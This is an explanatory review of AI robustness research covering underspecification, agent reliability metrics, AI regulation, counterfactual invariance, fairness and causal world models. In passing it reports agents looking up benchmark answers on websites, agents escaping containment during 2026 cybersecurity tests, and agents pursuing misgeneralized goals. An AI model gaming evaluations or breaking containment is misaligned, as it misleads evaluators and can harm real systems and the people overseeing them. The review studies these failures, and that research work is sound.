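The same thing happened in models intended for medical use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the random start of the last training stage. The copies' AUCs varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would have received one or the other by chance, and no one could have told which from the usual test results.

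In a third experiment, the researchers built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates of each other, so each model used a different selection. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their results for other people varied widely. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

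These experiments show that ties occur, but not that ties cause most failures. On the pixelated images, all 50 copies lost more than 50 points and differed from one another by only a few, so picking the best copy would have recovered little. However, D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the models that could tie, so the real variation may be larger.

### How safety engineers state a claim

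Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, documented evidence, and an operating envelope that lists the expected users, inputs, tools and kinds of drift. A benchmark average includes none of these, so they treat it as a measure of capability rather than reliability.

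Pan and colleagues also hold that when somebody changes the model, a prompt or a tool, the affected parts need new tests, because the old results describe the system before the change. Waymo's school-bus failure, which the company traced to a software release, fits this rule.

When a system leaves its operating envelope or a part fails, engineers want it to degrade gracefully, meaning that it loses performance gradually or drops into a reduced but safe mode. They also limit how severe failures may be. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite aviation, where equipment must pass tests of extreme temperature, vibration and lightning, and the target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours. Regulators accept minor faults far more often. An airline that reported only the average success rate of its flights would leave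 out most of what a regulator needs to know.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turned these practices into measurements for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. They divided reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
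|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, Brier score | Ask the agent to rate its confidence when it finishes |
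| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have a language model check the record of each run |

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds for each task. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, and rewards both good calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures.

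Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because averaging could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. They compute safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that require browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the others. They injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, renamed or reformatted data, and had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction.

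Over 24 months, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their success on tasks they could solve. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but several lost accuracy when a request was reworded, which is surprising because a crashed tool seems like the harder problem. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

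Recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than earlier ones, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, nearly all the agents were severely overconfident. This supports the claim about confident failure, although Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA.

The pages for individual agents, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2*, show how differently the dimensions can move on τ-bench:

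| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The weaker model has the higher robustness score because the metric compares each agent with its own normal accuracy, and an agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose. As with Freiesleben and Grote's formula, these scores are meaningful only alongside accuracy. The safety score improved because violations became rarer, falling from 64% of tasks to 5%. When GPT-5.2 broke a rule, the average severity was only slightly lower than for Claude 3 Haiku (0.63 against 0.70, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high), though the 0.63 is based on very few cases.

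Overall reliability scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combine both benchmarks, range from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, at 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.69, and the most accurate, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. The most accurate agent's error rate is therefore about 76% lower than the least accurate agent's, while its shortfall from perfect reliability is about 52% lower. Reliability still improves less than accuracy on this measure, but the gap is smaller than a chart of the raw scores suggests, because the least accurate agent's reliability is already much closer to the maximum than its accuracy is.

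The team also had to correct a mistake in the preprint's formula, which scored consistency as zero on any task where an agent had both succeeded and failed. *New Paper*, an early summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, therefore reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, whereas the corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also found many cases of agents visiting websites that host GAIA's answers, and they blocked those sites for the final version. An agent that looks up the answers scores high for a reason that would not hold in real use, like a network that reads the scanner marker.

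The results most relevant to counterfactual robustness come from tests that changed formats and wording, and these changes were mild. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include larger changes, such as a new version of a database's interface, so near-perfect scores on these tests don't show that agents would keep working after a real migration. They also used only one software set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about how any of these agents would behave in a particular company.

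### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness, which comes close to requiring evidence about how specific changes affect the system.

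The law does not specify which changes a system must be robust to (the domain, in Freiesleben and Grote's terms) or how much robustness is appropriate (the tolerance). It requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

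Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

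The amendment left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but allows exceptions to it. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission may limit the requirement for certain products if their own safety law protects people at least as well. Article 15 does not apply directly to another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors.

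In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future modifications, such as retraining on new data, along with the tests each must pass and an assessment of its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, also recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding.

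ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of reasoning to AI components, and requires a structured argument that they are safe as well as setting requirements for their data. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

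None of these texts requires a causal model. Article 15 even lets a provider achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A company could comply with an ordinary neural network if it could show that the whole system stays safe when conditions change.

### Is it cheaper to monitor and retrain?

A critic can accept that conditions change but still doubt that a model needs to be robust. A hospital could use the model only for patients like those in the training data, monitor its performance and retrain it when performance drops. Epic's second sepsis model did well after hospitals fine-tuned it on their own patients, and Waymo responded to flooded roads by restricting where and in what weather its cars drove. Rabanser and colleagues agree that reliability matters less when a person checks the output, and think this helps explain why AI coding assistants became popular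 despite their errors.

For many uses this is right. Where mistakes are cheap, visible and reversible, retraining may well be the better investment.

However, the strategy has drawbacks where mistakes are serious. Suppose a model assesses 100 patients a day at a hospital, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and doctors learn the true outcome after 30 days. By the time the first outcomes arrive, the model will have assessed 3,000 patients and made about 300 extra errors. Retraining also produces a new model, which may break a tie differently from the old one, so the hospital needs new evidence about how it behaves with, say, an unfamiliar camera. Restricting a model to safe conditions requires knowing which conditions are safe. The objection is therefore a reason not to use robust inference in every case, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence about named changes.

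Another objection is that better models will make the problem disappear, because a model that is always right is also consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from that accuracy. They estimate that autonomous work in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They concede that they could be wrong, and that a linear extrapolation of their data would reach perfect reliability in three years.

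There is also evidence that, across many models, higher in-distribution accuracy goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If this pattern always held, average accuracy would be a decent guide. According to Stanford HAI, Olawale Salaudeen and Koyejo respond that benchmarks with this pattern lack the kind of spurious correlation that hurts a model after a shift. These benchmarks are therefore a poor test for cases like the chest tube, where the more accurate model is the more dangerous one.

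### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A model can also keep its skills after a shift but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so this is another case in which the training data did not distinguish between two goals.

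The failure became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. They found similar behaviour in a maze, where an agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added examples from other kinds of training. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner and collected penalties. They also gave the language model Gopher worked examples of evaluating expressions, in which it always had to ask for the value of at least one unknown. Given an expression with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question.

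More recent incidents are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations from 2026 in which agents escaped containment and affected real systems. These cases don't by themselves show that training had instilled the wrong goal, because the testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards, and an agent that breaks out may be pursuing its assigned task by forbidden means.

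Goal misgeneralisation refutes the case for robustness if robustness means only that a model's skills persist when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues leave alignment with human values out of their study, and warn that an agent can score highly on reliability while pursuing goals the user never intended. A consistent and capable agent with such a goal could do more harm than one that breaks down.

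If the intended result must stay stable, however, the CoinRun agent is plainly not robust to moving the coin, and a test that moves it exposes the problem at once. Someone has to think of that test, which is easy in a game with one reward. But for an agent with a broad task, many goals may fit its training equally well, and no list of named changes is guaranteed to distinguish them all.

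## When does ignoring an irrelevant factor protect a model from shift?

Sometimes a developer can name a factor that should not matter, such as a film's genre when a model estimates how much a reviewer liked it, and can train the model to ignore that factor. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when this also keeps the model accurate after a distribution shift. The result depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs, and on why the factor and the outcome are correlated.

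### What it means to ignore a factor

Let X be the input, Y the outcome, f the model and Z the factor that should not matter. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except perhaps in cases that have probability zero. One can test a few such pairs by hand, for instance by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checking that the model still rates the review as positive. But the definition also covers changes that nobody knows how to make, such as turning a review of a comedy into the review that the same person would have written of an equally good horror film.

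Veitch and colleagues study two causal structures. In their causal example, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether other shoppers will mark it as helpful. The text causes the votes, because shoppers read before they vote. The irrelevant factor Z is the review's sentiment, so replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. In their anti-causal example, a model estimates a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review. Here the rating causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their opinion. Z is the film's genre, so replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant should not change the estimate.

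In both examples, the text has three parts:

| Part of the text | Product reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected by Z | The topic | General words of praise or blame |
| Affected by Z, with no causal link to Y | Cheerful wording that helps no reader | Stock vocabulary of the genre |
| Linked to both Z and Y | Useful detail that enthusiastic reviewers add | Sandler's name, if he makes good comedies but bad films of other kinds |

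An invariant model can use only the part of its input that Z does not affect, called W here. The theory depends only on W's place in the causal graph, so the contents of W don't have to be listed in advance.

Ordinary training often makes a model also rely on the rest of the text, because Z helps predict Y even where neither affects the other. One reason is confounding. If people who buy books write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more often, positive reviews will get more votes. Another is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do, so horror predicts a high rating in this dataset. Both correlations can change even if people write and vote as before, for example when a shop sells fewer books or when the model has to rate every film.

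### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Nobody can observe the same review under two genres, so we cannot directly check whether a model meets the definition. However, an invariant model produces a pattern in ordinary data that Veitch and colleagues call a signature.

In the film example, the rating influences W, and genre is correlated with the rating. Genre is therefore correlated with W too, but only through the rating. Among films with the same rating, this correlation disappears. Since an invariant model uses only W, its output must be independent of genre once the true rating is known:

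f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The product example is different if the correlation comes from confounding and there is no selection. W influences the votes, and sentiment is correlated with the votes, but nothing connects W with sentiment. The output of an invariant model must then be independent of sentiment without any condition:

f(X) ⊥ Z.

If the correlation in the product example comes from selection instead, the conditional signature applies again, provided there is no confounding and the association is "purely spurious". An association is purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about Y once W and Z are known.

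The two signatures are generally incompatible, so a developer has to choose. Suppose that 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films in a dataset are good. A model that got every film right would answer "good" at those rates, so its output would depend on genre even if it never used genre. A model that has to answer "good" at the same rate for both genres must make mistakes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound under which the two genres' error rates must then add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference between 70% and 30%. For example, a model that called half the films in each genre good would be wrong about at least 20% of each.

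The opposite, less obvious mistake is to enforce the conditional signature on a model that is already invariant. Suppose all positive product reviews are of books, all negative ones are of clothes, and half of each are detailed. Shoppers mark 90% of detailed book reviews and 50% of brief ones as helpful. For clothes, the figures are 50% and 10%. A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review, and only for those, ignores sentiment completely. Yet among reviews that are helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 64% of the positive ones (45 of every 70) and 83% of the negative ones (25 of every 30). Enforcing equal rates would push the model away from its invariant rule.

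### Training for the signature

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. For a factor and an outcome that each take the values 0 and 1, the penalty is one of these:

- marginal: MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))
- conditional: MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)), added up over y = 0 and y = 1

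Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. The training code estimates it from each batch of examples by comparing how similar the outputs are within each group and between groups. Other measures of dependence would also work, such as CIRCE, which *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes for the conditional signature.

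The method requires training examples labeled with Z or a good proxy for it. It can work with data from a single environment, unlike training methods that compare environments.

### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

The researchers tried both penalties on BERT, a language model from 2018. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The suffix agreed with the review's score in only 30% of the training examples, so a model could use it as a cue. The structure is anti-causal, because reviewers write to explain their scores.

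The researchers had added the suffixes themselves, so they could create exact counterfactuals by swapping them. Swapping changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of the reviews with the conditional penalty, which matches the structure, and 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews.

The researchers then used sentiment as the factor to ignore, with the star score as its proxy. Models predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing" (an anti-causal task) and whether a review had many helpful votes (a causal task). To test invariance, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

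They also changed how often sentiment agreed with the label, from 30% of the training reviews to up to 80% of the test reviews. Ordinary models lost accuracy as agreement rose, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, although they were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in training.

In these review experiments, the researchers created the correlation themselves. To count a review as helpful, they required a different number of votes for positive and negative reviews. The experiments therefore show that the penalty can work when a developer knows the causal structure, but not how often developers will identify it correctly.

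In a test on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model had to decide whether the second sentence contradicted the first, followed from it or did neither. The test used a correlation already in the data, which is that contradictions contain words such as "not" unusually often. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation while slightly reducing overall accuracy, and the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so its predictions were perfectly invariant but useless for the task.

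### When the best invariant model stays the best

Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee about shift. It holds when only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule changes, while the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each outcome stay the same. The model with the lowest error among all invariant models in training is then also the best invariant model after the shift, if one of these conditions holds:

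- The outcome causes the input.
- The input causes the outcome, the correlation comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- The input causes the outcome, the correlation comes only from confounding and is purely spurious, and W and the confounder have additive effects on the outcome.

For squared error or cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities), the best invariant model outputs the average of Y given W, so we only need to prove that this average does not change. In the film example, W depends on the rating in the same way before and after the shift, and each rating is as common as before, so the average rating given W stays the same.

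Additivity matters because without it, the confounder could change how W relates to the outcome. If detail made book reviews more helpful but clothing reviews less helpful, a model trained mostly on book reviews would learn a rule that fails on clothing reviews, even if it ignored sentiment completely.

The requirement that outcomes stay equally common is a serious restriction in medicine. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia labels were far more common at one training hospital than at the other. The guarantee would not cover a model moved between those hospitals, even if nothing else differed.

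The guarantee also applies only to comparisons among invariant models, so a model that uses Z might still do better. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model has the lowest worst-case risk over all shifts of this kind if, in addition, the association is purely spurious and no value of Z makes the outcome certain. The intuition is that a model that does better by using the correlation in one environment will do worse in another where the correlation is reversed. If only mild shifts are plausible, however, using the correlation can be more accurate, as it was with the scanner marker while the marker agreed with the disease in more than 80% of cases.

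Unless the association is purely spurious, invariance can discard information that improves predictions in every environment. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract example where the input is 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. A hypothetical test strip works the same way, turning blue only if the patient is infected (Y) and the laboratory has added a certain reagent (Z). Half the patients are infected, and the laboratory adds the reagent to half the samples at random. Of 1,000 strips, 250 turn blue, all from infected patients. The rule "blue means infected, anything else means healthy" is right for 750 patients.

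An invariant model would have to make the same prediction for an infected patient with and without the reagent, so it could not distinguish blue strips from the others. It could only assign everyone a 50% chance of infection. Yet a blue strip proves infection in every laboratory, however often the staff use the reagent.

### Does passing the independence test prove invariance?

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, agree that an invariant model must satisfy certain independences, but prove that the reverse does not follow. Their example has a factor Z and an output, each either 0 or 1. Every case then responds to Z in one of four ways and, as in the drug trial described earlier, very different mixtures of responses can produce the same data:

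| Response to Z | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Output always 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Output always 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Output equals Z | 0% | 50% |
| Output is the opposite of Z | 0% | 50% |

In both populations, half the outputs are 1 whatever the value of Z, so the output is independent of Z. But changing Z would change no outputs in population A and all of them in population B. Mixtures of the two fit the data equally well, so independence doesn't guarantee that even a small share of outputs would stay the same.

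Fawkes and Evans also show that, when all variables are discrete, invariant cases have measure zero among the causal models that satisfy the independences, so a model drawn at random from them would have no chance of being invariant. For almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable causally affected by Z. If Z affects every input, the only invariant function gives everyone the same answer. Exceptions need a coincidence, such as when changing Z always adds exactly 2 to a number, so a function can still use whether the number is even.

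This is a strong objection to treating a passed independence test as proof of invariance, and Veitch and colleagues call the signatures necessary but not sufficient. It is weaker against the penalty, because training does not pick models at random. In the suffix experiment, the researchers counted changed predictions directly and found few.

A model may also stay accurate without being invariant. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is enough to keep average loss constant when only the correlation between Z and Y changes. For example, a model that recognises 80% of good comedies and 80% of good horror films will recognise 80% of good films in any mixture of the two, even if changing a particular film's genre would have changed the model's answer. Conditional independence may therefore be enough for a company that cares only about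 average accuracy after such a shift, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether their own result would have been different if Z had been different.

Marginal independence is more fragile than conditional independence. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which two groups had equal rates of the outcome, then tested them on data in which the rates differed. For the model trained for marginal independence, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. For the model trained for conditional independence, the gap in error rates fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

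### Who decides which factors are irrelevant?

The theory takes the irrelevant factor Z as given, but choosing Z can be hard, as patient sex shows. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* treats sex as a factor that should not affect a patient's predicted wait in an emergency department. Ignoring sex would be a mistake when predicting breast cancer, which is far rarer in men. In *The influence of sex in diagnostic modelling of knee osteoarthritis*, adding sex-specific variables to a model significantly improved its predictions for women.

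Even within one image, a factor may be irrelevant in some ways and relevant in others. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that sex can affect torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how a disease appears in a chest X-ray. A developer might want a model to ignore breast tissue that obscures the lungs but still use real differences in the disease. In theory, the developer can require the model to be invariant to sex along some causal paths and not others. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had done this in medical imaging, and the required causal graph is hard to establish from data.

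When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to a person if its distribution would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. The paper leaves open which attributes deserve protection.

A model's predictions can still depend on an attribute after it is removed from the inputs. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer set prices by colour alone, it would overcharge them. In a simple linear model, including race as an input solves this, because the model can then separate the part of the colour preference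 that comes from aggression.

The signatures correspond to two standard criteria for fairness between groups. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds, which for a yes-or-no prediction means equal error rates across groups for people with the same true outcome. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show how the causal structure determines which group criterion, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They also argue that fairness need not reduce accuracy if the training data are biased and the goal is to predict accurately on unbiased data.

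One test of the claim about accuracy used a standard income dataset with an artificial protected attribute and several kinds of bias added. When the attribute distorted the recorded outcome, the counterfactually fair model was 77.0% accurate on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary model. On unbiased data, the fair model was 82.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary model. This 1.7-point gain was modest, and a model trained on unbiased data reached 86.7%.

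Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, went further and argued that the causal definition adds little to demographic parity. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied with a counterexample. Suppose a model scores people by how far they are above or below their own group's average, relative to the spread within that group. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions, their scores have the same distribution, so parity holds. But the data do not show whether a man who scores well among men would have scored equally well among women had he been a woman, which is the gap Fawkes and Evans identified. Even experiments often cannot settle such questions, so *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the answer as an assumption analysts must choose.

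It may be unclear what a counterfactual about race means. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to have been White. He might have had White parents but grown up in the same neighbourhood, or his whole family history might have been different. These interpretations could lead to different risk scores, so a model could be invariant under one but not another.

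Developers can still enforce marginal or conditional independence without settling this, but doing so lowers the model's performance. Parikh and colleagues tried both on seven datasets in which they had made the outcome rarer in one group. On the income dataset, marginal independence lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. Conditional independence lowered the AUC only to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08.

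On two chest X-ray tasks, both methods lowered the AUC by only 0.01 and narrowed the gap in error rates between the sexes. But both made calibration differ more between the sexes, so the same predicted risk corresponded to actual risks that were further apart for men and women. Neither method removed all information about sex, so stricter enforcement might have larger drawbacks.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that opposing causal models can always fit the same training data, and that every method for reducing bias involves an ethical choice about which causal pathways to keep. Developers can at least disclose that choice. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends that authors explain how they use sensitive features, in line with the NIH's requirement that researchers include biological sex as a variable or justify leaving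 it out.

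## Must a model that adapts to many shifts contain a causal model?

To train a model to ignore a factor, a developer has to know how that factor, the inputs and the outcome are causally related. It would be easier if a model could learn to cope with change just by seeing enough varied data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a model can't do well under every shift in a very large family unless it has learned a causal model of its environment. Here, having learned a causal model means that an observer can compute it from the trained model's responses to each shift.

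Richens and Everitt point out that a theorem from 1970 technically shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. People often read the theorem as showing that any good controller must contain a model of the system.

### Regret, local interventions and mixtures

The theorems are about agents, meaning anything that chooses a decision to maximise a utility. A diagnostic model counts as an agent if its decision is a diagnosis and its utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it decides. Regret is the expected utility a policy loses compared with the best policy in the same environment:

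δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

If the best possible accuracy at a hospital is 90% and a model reaches 85%, its regret there is 0.05.

Richens and Everitt build their shifts from local interventions, which replace each value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. A local intervention can set the variable to a constant, add two degrees to every temperature reading or swap yes and no. Giving a drug only to patients with a fever is not local, because the change depends on another variable. This restriction avoids the need to know part of the causal graph in advance, since an intervention that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X.

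A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with specified probabilities. If a coin always lands heads, a single local intervention cannot make it fair, because it maps every heads to the same outcome, but a mixture can, by setting the coin to heads half the time and tails half the time. Mixtures can produce any distribution over the environment's variables.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about such shifts:

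- **Theorem 1:** For almost all environments, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of everything upstream of the utility.
- **Theorem 2:** If the policies have a regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate causal model. Its errors vanish at δ = 0 and grow linearly while δ is small.
- **Theorem 3:** Conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the optimal policy after any such shift, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If its probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret grows linearly with the error.

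"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as when one variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on the other's average. The agent's choices can't reveal the first variable because it never affects which decision is best.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

Suppose a model predicts whether patients on a ward have an infection. It has no data on individual patients, so it makes the same prediction for everyone, and its utility is the share of predictions that are correct. Half the patients are vaccinated. Of these, 30% are infected, compared with 90% of the unvaccinated patients. An observer knows how the predictions are scored, but not these figures or whether vaccination affects infection.

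The observer tells the model that everyone on the ward has had the vaccine, and it guesses "healthy". This reveals only that more than half of vaccinated patients are healthy. To find the exact share, the observer mixes in an intervention with a certain result, so that a share q of the patients have had the vaccine and an imaginary experimenter has infected all the others. If 70% of vaccinated patients are healthy, "healthy" is right for 0.7q of all the patients and "infected" is right for 1 − 0.7q. The two guesses are equally good at q = 5/7, so the model's guess flips there as the observer lowers q from 1.

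The observer, who doesn't know the 0.7, calls it h and solves hq = 1 − hq at the flip. This gives h = 1/(2q) = 0.7. The same method works for the other cases:

| What the model hears about vaccination | Best guess | Mixed with | Flip at q = | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has had the vaccine | Healthy | Everyone infected | 5/7 | 70% healthy |
| Nobody has had the vaccine | Infected | Everyone healthy | 5/9 | 90% infected |
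| Nothing has changed | Infected | Everyone healthy | 5/6 | 60% infected |

Setting vaccination changes how many people are infected, so an arrow runs from vaccination to infection. If the arrow ran the other way, for example because infected people missed their appointments, vaccinating everyone would not change the number of infections, and all three flips would be at 5/6. The last row also gives the vaccinated share v, since 0.3v + 0.9(1 − v) = 0.6 only if v is one half. The observer now has the whole causal model. The infection rates come from an abstract example that Ceriscioli and Mohan work through in the same way in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

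With more variables, the observer starts with those that directly affect the utility, then works upstream through their causes. At each step, the observer fixes the variables off the path being traced, leaving one unknown probability to solve for. The web post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent must account for each link in the chain to keep control of the utility when anything upstream may change.

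### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may flip too early or too late. If the permitted regret is 0.05, a model that is given the information that everyone is vaccinated can make either guess as long as their expected accuracies differ by no more than five points. It can then flip anywhere from q = 0.68 to q = 0.75, so the observer would estimate the healthy share at between 67% and 74%. With a regret of 0.01, the estimate narrows to between 69.3% and 70.7%. Effects smaller than this uncertainty can go undetected, so the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but the method adds no false ones.

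Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They drew the probabilities, the utility function and the causal direction at random. To simulate an imperfect agent, they computed the best decision and, whenever the other decision was within the permitted regret, chose between the two at random. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure found the correct causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

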